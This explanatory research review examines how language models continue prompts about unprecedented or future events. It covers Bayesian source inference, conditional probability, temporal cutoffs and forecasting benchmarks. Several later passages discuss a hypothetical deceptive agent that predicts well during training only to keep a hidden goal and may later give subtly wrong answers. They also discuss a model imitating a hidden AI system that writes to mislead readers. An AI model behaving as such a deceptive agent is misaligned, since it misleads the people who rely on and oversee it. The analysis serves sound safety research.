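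The proof requires each specialist to differ from the general model only in its own part of the output, and these parts must not overlap. In the simplest version, the parts must also be statistically independent. Another version allows a skill to depend on the text so far, as in a trigonometry proof where each step determines which identity to use next. This version allows at most one specialist to differ from the general model at any point.

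The formula can go wrong when two specialists influence the same word. Suppose the general model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, and both specialists give "yes" 80%. The formula then gives "yes" about 94%, which is reasonable if the specialists have independent evidence but too high if they both learned the same thing. In the Lisbon report, what the model learned about pension funds and about armies would affect many of the same words. Kumar and colleagues also prove a version in which the skills act on separate hidden features of the text instead of words, but someone would still have to show that such features exist.

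The theorem is about separate models combined by an explicit formula. It doesn't show that a single model trained on a large corpus combines its skills this way, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why pretraining would satisfy their conditions. The conditions must also hold on the prompt in question, and the training loss cannot ensure that they do when the prompt is novel.

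Their test on real models was encouraging but limited. They combined a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, with two fine-tuned versions of it, one for mathematics and one for programming. The combination scored 30.5% on a programming test, above the programming specialist's 24.4%. On mathematical word problems, it scored 41.2%, below the mathematics specialist's 50.2%. With more than two specialists, output quality fell sharply.

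### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence that AI systems can combine ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as new results on open problems and includes versions of proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

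These results rule out the idea that AI systems only recombine stored text superficially. No corpus contained a proof of a problem that was still open, and a proof fails if a single essential step doesn't follow. Many of the steps use known techniques, but arranging those techniques into a long, correct and previously unknown argument is compositional generalization, and mathematicians do much the same.

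The results are much weaker evidence of what a base model does by default. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so a huge search over different prompts does not explain them. But most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, which is more than enough to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Developers also usually train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, which changes the aim from predicting a document to solving a problem.

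A base model may be able to combine ideas correctly without doing so in its most likely continuation. Fu and Liu found a small-scale example in their fine-tuned assistants. Training with rewards improved the models' first answers on new combinations. But when each model could answer the same question many times, models trained only to imitate correct examples were about as likely to give at least one right answer as those trained with rewards. Much of the ability was present before the reward training, which mainly made correct combinations more probable.

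In mathematics, people can check attempted proofs and keep only those that pass, but there is no such test for a continuation of the Lisbon report. A model could combine pension funds and armies skilfully in either a sober news story or a satire, so its skill at combining them does not determine which one it writes.

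## What does a model infer from a prompt describing something it finds almost impossible?

A model that can write about pension funds and armies in either a news story or a satire has to produce one or the other. We might predict which by supposing that the model infers where a text comes from as a Bayesian reasoner would. It would start with a probability for each kind of document, update those probabilities on the words of the prompt, and continue the text accordingly. If models work like this, they will continue most reports of near-impossible events as fiction. Some evidence suggests that they do, but it is limited.

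### Evidence of a text, not of an event

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. A camera pointed at a vault may show a diamond because the diamond is there, or because a thief has put a screen in front of the lens. A system can predict the picture well without revealing which. For a language model, the "camera" is everything between the world and the corpus, including writers, the sites that publish them, and the developers who collect and filter the text.

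A prompt is an observation conditional, meaning that the model conditions on having seen the text, not on the text being true. If a user writes that Portugal has dissolved itself, the model has to infer what most probably produced that text.

What a model infers depends on what it has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a text in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has learned little about him might infer that he wanted to be closer to his family. If the model has learned that he grew up there, it would have to infer another reason, possibly an earthquake.

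### The odds for a strange report

For the priors, suppose that one document in 100 million is a genuine report of an event as strange as the one in the prompt, and that one in 100,000 is fiction about such an event. For the likelihoods, suppose that half of the genuine reports open the way the prompt does, with a dateline and a flat statement of fact, but only one in 20 of the fictional pieces does, since most stories about the end of a state are not written as wire reports.

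Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{fiction} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{10^{-5} \times 0.05}{10^{-8} \times 0.5} = \frac{5 \times 10^{-7}}{5 \times 10^{-9}} = 100$$

The format is ten times more typical of news, but that cannot make up for a prior a thousand times smaller. (The exact wording of the prompt is far less probable than either likelihood. If it is equally improbable in both kinds of document, it cancels.)

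The model's prediction is then a weighted average over the possible sources $s$:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{next} \mid s, \text{prompt})$$

About 99% of the continuations sampled from this model would continue the prompt as a story. They might keep the style of a wire report for several paragraphs, because the imagined author began that way, but the events would differ from those in a real report. In a story, the fund's director might announce a plan to retire the army, while a real report would probably go on to the opposition's reaction.

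The prompt is still strong evidence that the report is real, raising the probability from one in 100 million to about one in 100.

### What a few more details can do

Each further detail multiplies the odds that the prompt is fiction by the ratio of the detail's probability in fiction to its probability in genuine reports. Suppose the prompt includes a notice that an earlier version misspelled the director's name, and such notices appear in one in 50 genuine reports but only one in 5,000 fictional ones. Odds of 100 to 1 then become even. If the prompt instead mentions that the director smiled before answering, and this is ten times as common in fiction, the odds rise to 1,000 to 1.

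Hubinger and colleagues suggest using this deliberately. To get a model to treat a surprising document as genuine when continuing it, someone could add other observations to the prompt, such as copies of the document from several different days (none of them 1 April), detailed analysis by other people, and coverage in reliable outlets.

Extra details can shift the model's inference only so far, because they are not independent. A satirist who invents one correction notice may well invent a second. Once the first is in the prompt, the second could be equally likely whether the report is real or satire, in which case it wouldn't change the inference. A web address doesn't settle the question either, since it is also text that somebody could have faked or mislabelled.

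In a small demonstration by Hubinger and colleagues, a few extra words changed how a model continued a title. They gave a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI assistant, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend). The model wrote that there is no single solution, as most pages with that title probably would. When the title began with "ARC Technical Report", which names a research group in the field, the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution. These are single outputs from an assistant, so they only illustrate the idea. They also show a limit of observation conditionals, since the second prompt makes it likely that the document claims a solution, whether or not it contains one.

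### Tiny priors and large consequences

The worked example's conclusion is only as reliable as its priors. This table varies the prior for a genuine report and keeps the other three numbers fixed.

| Prior for a genuine report | Odds, fiction to genuine | Continuations that are stories |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 to 1 | 50% |
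| $10^{-5}$ | 1 to 10 | 9% |

A prior of $10^{-8}$ is hard to justify over one of $10^{-6}$. Nobody has ever published a genuine report of this event, so the prior has to come from how often other unprecedented events have appeared in the news, and that depends on which events count as similar. Governments collapse fairly often, states rarely disappear, and no state has ever been transferred to a pension fund.

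Training does little to correct this estimate. If the true frequency is $10^{-8}$ and a model's implicit estimate is $10^{-6}$, the error adds about a millionth of a nat per document to its loss. Two models with practically the same loss could therefore be at opposite ends of this table. Even if every language model were a perfect Bayesian, people could not predict how a given model would continue the Lisbon report without knowing its priors to within a factor of about ten.

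### When the probability is exactly zero

If the prior for genuine reports were zero, no added detail could raise it, and the model would always infer that the prompt was fiction. If the prompt has probability zero under every hypothesis, the odds are zero over zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability is undefined. This happens with the prompt "abaa" when the language contains only strings of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s.

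Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the formula or the idea of conditional probability is at fault. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, blames the formula. One of his examples is a point chosen at random on a perfect sphere. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. The equator has no area, so the probability of landing on it is zero, and the formula gives no answer. Hájek concludes that the formula constrains conditional probabilities when the condition has a definite probability above zero, but does not define them. He argues that conditional probability should be the basic notion, with the ordinary probability of an event defined as its probability given something certain.

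Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, accepts Hájek's sphere example but rejects some of his other cases. In one, a coin has landed heads and everyone knows it, and Hájek holds that the probability of tails, given tails, is still 1. Easwaran replies that nobody has any use for probabilities conditional on something they have completely ruled out. That seems fair for coins, but a user can type a prompt, such as "abaa", that the training distribution rules out.

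Several systems allow for such conditions. The philosopher Karl Popper took the probability of one statement given another as his starting point, and one of his axioms does the work of the ratio:

$$P(A \text{ and } B, \text{ given } C) = P(A, \text{ given } B \text{ and } C) \times P(B, \text{ given } C)$$

When the last factor is above zero, dividing by it gives the usual formula. When it is zero, both sides are zero whatever $P(A, \text{ given } B \text{ and } C)$ is, so the equation does not determine that value.

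In many cases a Popper function amounts to a stack of ordinary distributions. To condition on something, we use the first distribution from the top that gives it a positive probability, and calculate the usual ratio there. For the language of *a*s and *b*s, the top distribution would contain the real texts, such as "aabb", and the next might contain texts with equal numbers of both letters in the wrong order. The prompt "abaa" has probability zero in the top distribution and a positive probability in the next, so the finished text should have equal numbers of both letters. Another stack could have the same top distribution, and so agree about every text in the language, but have texts with more *a*s than *b*s below it. Under that stack, a text that starts with "abaa" should finish with more *a*s than *b*s.

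The mathematician Alfréd Rényi instead let the user of the theory list which conditions are allowed. His system can do without unconditional probabilities. For example, no ordinary distribution makes every whole number equally likely, but in Rényi's system each number from 1 to 10 can have a probability of 1/10, given that the number is one of those ten. For prompts, this would mean choosing which ones should have a correct continuation and leaving out the rest, such as random strings of tokens.

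Easwaran prefers a third approach, which goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms. A conditional probability in this approach depends on both the condition and the set of alternatives that the condition belongs to. The sphere example shows why. Suppose a random point on the sphere lies on a particular circle through both poles. How likely is the point to be within 30 degrees of a pole?

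- If the circle is one of the lines of longitude, the answer is about 13%. That is the share of the sphere's surface that lies so close to a pole, and every line of longitude is alike.
- If someone redraws the map so that the poles lie where this circle used to cross the equator, the same stretch of the circle is now near the new equator. The answer becomes 50%.

Similarly, if we interpret "abaa" by imagining a source that makes mistakes, how we should expect the text to continue depends on the kind of mistake, even as mistakes become ever rarer. If a mistake replaces one letter with the other, "abaa" is almost certainly "aaaa" with one letter wrong, and the finished text will have two more *b*s than *a*s. If a mistake runs two texts together, "abaa" is "ab" followed by the start of another text, and the finished text will have equal numbers of each letter.

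A language model already has the form that Hájek recommends. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* treats a language model as a list of conditional probability distributions, one for each prompt. The list includes a distribution even for prompts like "abaa", on which two models can differ while giving every text the same probability.

Treating conditional probability as basic therefore allows an answer to an impossible prompt but does not determine what it is. The symmetry of the sphere determines the 1/2 for the equator, but nothing comparable is available for "abaa". Conditional probabilities may also be unable to rank impossible prompts by how impossible they are. A dart is more likely to hit the exact centre of a target than 0 is to equal 1, although both have probability zero, and Pruss (2025), in *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional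 probabilities*, argues that conditional probabilities alone cannot provide such comparisons.

### Does a broken rule count as evidence?

Small networks offer one way to test whether an odd prompt changes what a model expects. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros and colleagues explain their ideal predictor with a story. Bob has a language model. His enemy Charlie tampers with one of its texts to make an opening the model would never write, and Alice has to predict how the model will continue. Alice can learn nothing about Bob's model from the opening, because Charlie made it, so she should rely on what she learned from the model's ordinary texts. If she thought the model had written "abaa" itself, she should instead conclude that it sometimes puts an *a* after a *b*, and expect it to do so again.

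As Alice would predict, none of the trained networks put an *a* after a *b* in the part they added in this language, at least at their best point in training. People in the informal pilot avoided doing so in about 62% of their answers, perhaps because they had seen only three examples of the language and took the prompts as further evidence about it.

But every text in the networks' training data obeyed the rule, so the networks saw no examples of careless writing, which is common in real corpora. Base models given oddly tokenized prompts, as described earlier, continued in what looked like misspelled English, as would be expected if they had inferred a careless writer. A model can presumably attribute a prompt only to kinds of sources it has learned about.

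### Continuing a text and answering a question

Tests of large models mostly use assistants and often ask them directly whether a text is genuine. Wagner and Abend explain that the results are easy to misread because estimating how a text would continue and giving the best response to a question are different tasks with different ideal distributions. Asked whether the Earth is flat or round, a model that matched the views of the American public would answer "flat" about 10% of the time, while a model that aimed at accuracy never would.

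Suppose the odds that a report is fiction are 3 to 1. A base model that continued it 100 times should write about 75 stories and 25 news reports. An assistant classifying the report as accurately as possible should answer "fiction" all 100 times, since that is the better guess. Its unanimous answers would look like certainty even though the probability is only 75%. Neither result measures the probability that a parliament would ever do such a thing. Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model to state that probability in words, although this relies on the model's ability to judge something other than text.

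They also describe how assistant training fits into the Bayesian picture. Let $f$ be the way a writer turns beliefs into text, such as reporting faithfully or guessing. Then

$$p(f \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(f)\; p(\text{prompt} \mid f)$$

Rewarding a model for good responses changes $p(f)$, and putting sample answers in the prompt changes the second factor. If this is right, an assistant may still reason about where a text came from, but with different priors from its base model. Because their conclusions depend so much on these priors, the two models could easily disagree about the same report.

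### Real news taken for fiction

Hubinger and colleagues ran an informal test of this kind on an earlier version of GPT-3.5. They asked it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, changing only the dates. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its judgements were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The process behind these answers was much cruder than a careful weighing of sources.

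A recent example is Gemini 3, a Google assistant released in November 2025 whose pretraining data ended in 2024. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025 by showing it news articles and images from that year, but it dismissed them as fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date once it had internet access. This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic. If the leading hypothesis is that a user is playing a trick, more articles from that user are hardly evidence against it, whereas a search brings in text that the user did not choose.

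Other users published parts of the model's written reasoning. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the model mistook a writer's real draft for fiction, partly because the draft mentioned GPT-5, and began editing it for internal consistency. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from early 2026, collects reasoning about ordinary search results. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model wrote that news from 2026 "screams alternate reality or satire". In other cases, it mistook real news for a forecasting exercise or a test of how it handled imaginary scenarios.

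All of this material was real, so the reasoning in each case underestimated the chance that the world had changed. The answers were still nearly always reasonable. For example, the model named the actual head of the department. An assistant can therefore conclude that a text is probably fiction and still answer as though it were true, whereas a base model only continues the document.

None of these accounts measured how often this happened, and people tend to publish the unusual cases. An assistant also probably gives more weight than a base model to the possibility of a test, since developers constantly test assistants and write about doing so. Still, anyone estimating the odds of different explanations for a strange prompt should include a test, along with fiction and jokes.

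### Premises that contradict what a model knows

Even after recognising a premise as fictional, a model can continue the Lisbon report sensibly only if it drops the fact that a government commands the army and keeps nearly everything else it learned about armies. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, illustrate the difficulty with a question: if Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France while still using the fact that the tower is in Paris.

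They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking), then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on yes-or-no questions about causes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fits what the model knows | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | About 50% |

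Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90% on premises that added something new, but barely helped with contradictions. GPT-5 was almost always right when the premise was irrelevant to the question, so extra information alone does not explain the models' errors.

Yamin and colleagues interpret the low scores as a failure to override stored facts, and they note that assistant training, which rewards factual accuracy, probably contributes. The scores could also reflect uncertainty about what the question means. A false statement in a question may be a premise to accept for the sake of argument or a mistake by the user. An assistant that takes it for a mistake will answer about real rain and real cacti and be marked wrong. The models' answers switched between the stored fact and the premise, as one would expect if the models were unsure which reading was intended,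 but a model that could not do the reasoning might produce the same pattern.

A story or a news report removes some of this ambiguity, because nobody expects the next paragraph to correct the first. The cactus questions may therefore understate how well a model can maintain a strange premise throughout a document. They still suggest that a model may begin the Lisbon report with the pension fund in charge and have the minister of defence giving the orders a few paragraphs later.

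## Can a base model predict a situation nobody has written about?

The training loss doesn't guarantee that a base model can predict a situation nobody has written about, and the little available evidence suggests that base models often continue such prompts as a writer from the period of their training data would. This matters because some researchers hope to get useful work out of base models by having them predict such situations. Hubinger and colleagues propose giving a powerful model the opening of a document from a world where a long research effort succeeded, and letting it predict the results. Their main example is AI safety research, though they expect the same difficulties with any equally hard task.

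The proposal is attractive because the model would only predict what people write. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from a language model, as long as the model predicts people and not other AI systems, which might be dangerous. But they concede that a model known only to have been trained on prediction "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution", and that nobody could safely use it for anything. The proposal therefore depends on what kind of predictor training produces.

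### One prompt, four kinds of model

A prompt of the kind they have in mind, but about medicine, might be:

> NEUROLOGY REVIEW, March 2045. After nineteen years of work and four failed trials, our group can explain what causes Alzheimer's disease. The cause is

Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a trained language model might be. Four of them would continue this prompt in very different ways.

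| What the model is | How it continues the prompt |
|---|---|
| A loose collection of heuristics | With phrases that often follow "the cause is" in medical articles, perhaps contradicting itself two paragraphs later |
| A simulator of authors | As one likely author would, such as a neurologist of the 2020s imagining a breakthrough, and with no more insight than that author has |
| A predictive model of the world | With what researchers would probably report by 2045, or with what someone today would publish under that date |
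| A deceptive agent | With whatever serves its own goal, which could be a good answer or a wrong one that takes years to expose |

A deceptive agent here means a system with some other goal that predicts well during training only because this lets it keep that goal.

All four could have the same training loss, and we could not tell them apart from a single answer. If asked what causes Alzheimer's disease, which nobody knows, any of the four could produce a fluent paragraph about protein deposits in the brain. Hubinger and colleagues suggest checking whether the predicted events unfold as real events do, but they admit that this check is fuzzy.

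They expect highly capable models to be neither sets of loose heuristics nor simulators of authors. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts a reporter's next sentence well needs to represent the mayor the reporter is writing about. The model would probably represent distant things in less detail than nearby ones. They also think predicting people takes some ability to search for good solutions, which loose heuristics lack.

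This argument is convincing for familiar text. But a model could use its knowledge of the world to predict every report in its training corpus and still fall back on stock phrases for a report from 2045, and its training loss would be the same. A more capable model is more likely to have a picture of the world, but that doesn't mean it will use that picture when a prompt describes a situation nobody has written about.

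### The world behind the camera

The account that Hubinger and colleagues hope for is the predictive model of the world. They compare a corpus to the pictures from a camera, as described earlier. Behind the pictures is a world with many states that the camera never records, such as a researcher's plans or the contents of a laboratory freezer. In their picture, the model links these hidden states by cause and effect, from the past into the future. It would then continue a prompt in three steps:

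1. Work backwards from the prompt to the states of the world that would most probably have produced it.
2. Work forwards from those states, using what it has learned about how one state leads to another.
3. Predict the text that the resulting world would put in front of the camera.

In one of their examples, someone conditions the model on a researcher starting a project and then asks for the outcome a year later. To answer, the model has to predict the year of work in between. A later observation can also be evidence about an earlier time. For example, if people dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday.

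A model that has learned rules of cause and effect could handle new situations because those rules also apply to situations its training texts don't describe. A list of all past eclipses and a model of the orbits of the Earth and Moon both fit the historical record, but only the orbital model predicts the total solar eclipse of 12 August 2045.

Research findings are harder to predict than eclipses. Existing text may not contain enough information to determine the cause of Alzheimer's disease, for example. If so, even a perfect predictor could only assign probabilities to the possible findings. A paper sampled from it would present one of those findings as confidently as a published paper would. The model could correctly predict how such a paper reads and how the research was done, but still be wrong about the disease.

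### Has the camera stopped?

Dates cause a further problem, because all training text comes from the past. Suppose a model's camera records whatever people publish on certain websites, and the corpus ends in 2026. The training text fits at least two descriptions of this camera:

- **It keeps recording.** A text dated 2045 may then be genuine, and the model should predict what people will write in that year.
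- **It stopped in 2026.** Someone must then have written the text by 2026 under a false date, and the model should continue it as fiction, a forecast or a joke.

Both descriptions can give every text up to 2026 the same probability, so the training loss can be the same for both. Hedging between them also barely increases a model's loss. Suppose a model reserves a one-in-a-million chance that a document comes from 2045, and one training document in ten million falsely claims to be from that year. Under that model, a 2045 date is ten times as likely to be genuine as false.

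A model might leave the end date open because corpora contain documents from many different years and developers often train a finished model further on newer text. Hubinger and colleagues give both reasons, but their best guess is that current models mostly predict a counterfactual present rather than the future. They use this term for a version of today's world in which somebody has produced the text in the prompt.

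They acknowledged that their evidence was thin. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they explicitly asked for a text from the future, and its judgements of future-dated news were erratic, as described earlier. They had also planned to publish an example in which adding a future date to a title led to a better answer, but withdrew it after further tests convinced them that the effect "wasn't clearly real".

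A model confined to the present could be less useful, because it would predict only achievements that are plausible now, and it could also be more dangerous. A complete solution to a famous problem would be so surprising today that the most likely explanation might be a strange one, such as a hidden AI system that wrote the document to mislead its readers. The model would then imitate that system. It might instead predict text from a present in which the research is further along, which would be harmless. Predicting the real future is also risky, because powerful AI systems with harmful aims may exist by 2045, and a good predictor would reproduce their writing. Hubinger and colleagues don't say which kind of model is better.

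### Teaching a model about dates

They do think developers could train a model to predict the future, and they suggest two methods. One is to train on documents in date order, so that the model always has to predict text newer than anything it has processed. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (2024) had a similar aim and defined the task of predicting one year's documents from those of all earlier years.

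With this method, a model that treated every new date as a sign of fiction would have a high loss on each day's news. The loss therefore favours a model that treats new dates as genuine, though only for dates shortly after the newest text it has seen. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model would be trained on either many short steps into the future or a few long ones. A rule such as "dates within a year of the newest text are genuine, and later ones are fiction" could fit all the short steps. Going from one day ahead to nineteen years ahead is a form of length generalization, with the same uncertainty about which rule the model would follow.

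The other method is to label every training text with its true date and web address. A novel set in 2045 but published in 2019 would be labeled 2019, so the model could learn to distinguish the date of writing from the date in the story. Someone could then ask for a text labeled 2045. Placing the labels at random points in the documents would also let users ask the model to estimate when a text was written. *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models* (2021) describes an early version of this idea, which attaches a time token to each text and can hide the token so that the model has to predict the date.

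Labels solve only part of the problem, because no training text has the label 2045. If each year had its own token, the model would have learned nothing about the token for 2045. If the label used ordinary digits, the model would have to extend what it had learned about years such as 2019 and 2026. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) gives some reason for caution about extending a pattern this way. It reports that models that turn texts into lists of numbers could place dated texts in order between two known dates, but that later dates did not fall on the continuation of a time axis drawn through past dates.

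Hubinger and colleagues also mention filtering out training text that makes the desired situation implausible. A model might then predict that situation without being given a future date, but only if it doesn't learn to predict the filter instead.

### Models whose future has already happened

Researchers can study these questions with models trained only on old text, because people know what happened next. Quite a few such models now exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and mentions a series of twelve English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, yearly models from 1999 to 2024, and the Ranke-4B models, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

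The 1913 and 1930 models described at the start have a higher loss on events after their cutoffs, though Levine and colleagues found that the 1930 model's loss levelled off after the 1960s. *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that ordinary language models get worse at predicting text the longer after their training period it was written, and that making the models larger doesn't solve this alone.

These results show that the models have cutoffs, but not whether they predict only documents written before the cutoff or also forecast later ones. Luo and colleagues measured the loss on sentences of the form "This took place in 1964". Nobody writing in 1913 would have put that sentence in a factual document, so a model that predicts only 1913 documents should assign it a low probability. A model that forecasts 1964 should also assign a low probability to most of the events, because they were hard to foresee.

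Luo and colleagues also asked models to explain events and give their years. The chat version of the 1930 model got 34.5% of events before its cutoff right and 0.0% of those after it, so it rarely gets an event right by luck. The 1913 base model got only 0.9% of events before its cutoff right, so its failure on later events is weak evidence of where its knowledge ends.

A model's descriptions of the future are more revealing. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the chat version of the 1930 model described 2026 as a world of railways, cheap novels and steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. The model apparently repeated the kind of thing earlier writers had said about the distant future rather than extending the trends of its own time. We would expect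 this if a model could only reproduce what was already written, but it is a single answer from a model with some assistant training.

The same model's answer to a question about a second world war included the claim that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and a warning of possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. All of this could have appeared in a newspaper editorial of 1930. The model's training text contained some leaked details of the actual war, so even if the forecast had been better, it would have been hard to tell whether it was a real prediction.

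Results on computer programming are more encouraging. Levine and colleagues tested models trained on text from before 1931, which contains no Python code. They put examples of Python functions in the prompt and gave the models 100 attempts at each programming problem. The models solved a few, and larger models solved more. One model, given a function that encodes a cipher, wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. The models had therefore learned something usable about a subject absent from their corpus, but they had examples to work from, which a prompt from 2045 would not include.

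### What year does a base model think it is?

The verb tenses a model predicts can be used to test which year it treats as the present. A writer today would continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and "In 2045 there" probably with "will". In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for the first year at which a model gives present and future forms more probability than past forms. Across 13 base models, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

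Base models therefore behave as if the present were roughly the end of their corpus. Counting which verbs follow which years in the training data gives a similar turning point, so the models don't need a model of the world to do this. The OLMo 2 models went through two stages of pretraining on different data, and their turning point moved forward by two years between the stages. The turning point in the counts also moved forward, by four or six years depending on the counting method.

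A document actually written in 2045 would use the past tense for 2035. To test whether a prompt can produce this shift in tense, van Adrichem and colleagues told an instruction-tuned version of a small OLMo 2 model that the current year was a different one, between 1900 and 2250. When asked for the year, the model gave the one it had been told 94.6% of the time. But it switched tenses at that year in only 1.7% of cases, and the switch always fell between 2019 and 2030. Among other recent models, the best rate of switching at the stated year was 53.3%.

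This result counts against the idea that these models keep track of time with a single hidden state, because changing that state should have changed both the stated year and the tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues examined the internals of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model and found that it chose a tense much as it would recall a fact about the particular year. The same mechanism also responded to four-digit numbers that were not dates, so it looks more like a heuristic than a comparison between two points in time.

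The test covers only one small piece of grammar, and a one-line statement of the date is weaker evidence than a long document full of details from 2045. Editing the model's weights also moved the turning point to within six years of every target, so a model can behave as if it were a different year, though a short prompt rarely makes it do so. Someone who prompts a base model with a report from 2045 may want to check the output for sentences that treat the 2030s as the future.

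Base models don't give one consistent answer when prompted directly for the current year. When given phrases such as "The year is" to continue, the OLMo 2 base models produced years that averaged between 2011 and 2016, although their training data ran to 2023. This is reasonable for a model that predicts documents, because a document in the corpus could come from many different years.

Google DeepMind traced Gemini 3's habit of taking real news for fiction mostly to the answers used in assistant training. It trained a Gemini 3 base model on the same questions with answers from different sources. The model still treated later dates as false when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers came from the OLMo training data. The habit is therefore weak evidence that base models regard later dates as false, or of how one would continue a report from 2045.

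### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions test more directly whether models can make useful predictions about events after their training data ends. Researchers usually grade the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

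*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models' forecasts of events from before and after their training cutoffs. For the earlier events, the models had to act as though they did not know what had happened. Their average error was 0.11 on the earlier events and 0.24 on the later ones, while human forecasters averaged 0.232 and 0.243. Each model's error jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. So the models could not set aside what they knew. Without that knowledge, they were about as accurate as the human forecasters, and barely better than always answering 50% on these questions.

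*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) finds no such jump for Claude models on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.196 before its cutoff and 0.186 after it, which was 0.03 better than forecasts based only on how often such events happen. The two results may be compatible, since memory helps only with events that people wrote a lot about. Prominent events were no harder than obscure ones before the cutoff, but they were harder after it.

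The average correlation between the errors of the models in that comparison also rose after the cutoff, from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the increase came from the Claude models. This could mean that related models extrapolate in similar ways when they cannot rely on memory, which would make their answers to new prompts less arbitrary. It could also mean that some events were hard for any forecaster to predict.

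Models can therefore make somewhat informed predictions about things nobody had written about when their training data ended. But these models were assistants from 2025 that answered direct questions, usually about the near future. A base model with the same knowledge might not use it when continuing a document, just as a novelist who follows politics closely can still write an unlikely election.

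Prompting has a similar limitation when researchers want a modern model to imitate the past. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, cites an argument by Underwood and colleagues that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronisms from such imitations. This is one reason researchers train historical models from scratch.

### Is prediction a simple goal?

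Hubinger and colleagues' main argument for expecting a genuine predictor is about simplicity. Any model with a very low loss needs extensive knowledge of the world, whatever its goal. Given that knowledge, the goal "predict the next token" takes very few extra bits to specify, while "satisfy human preferences" would take many more because it requires defining what counts as a preference. A predictor is therefore about as simple as an agent with some simple goal of its own, so a bias towards simplicity favours a deceptive agent less than it would under other kinds of training.

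Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor also needs a rule for what its "camera", the process that collects its data, would record in unfamiliar conditions, and that many such rules fit the training data. The simplest might be to consider every possible source of the data, including a simulation of the whole world the model observes. A deceptive agent might avoid the complexity of such a rule, because it can work out during use which answers serve its goal. But it would still need some way to tell whether it was achieving that goal, which also adds complexity. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the comparison between the predictor and the deceptive agent depends on which camera is simplest, and they recommend collecting training data by as simple a procedure as possible.

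Nobody can currently measure these complexities, and the tense results suggest a problem even for an honest predictor. Base models learn roughly when their data ends because this helps them predict verbs, so a camera that stops at that date may be barely more complex than one with no end date.

In a comment, AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau questioned another part of the argument, Hubinger and colleagues' claim that a model's understanding of its own situation does little to lower its loss in pretraining. He said this seemed to conflict with their worry about models reasoning about where their data comes from, and that such understanding should become more useful as developers select training text more carefully. Hubinger answered that it does matter in pretraining, but less than in training where a model acts in the world. If Pfau is right, better models will have a more accurate idea of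 how and when people collected their data, which would make them more likely to treat a date of 2045 as false.

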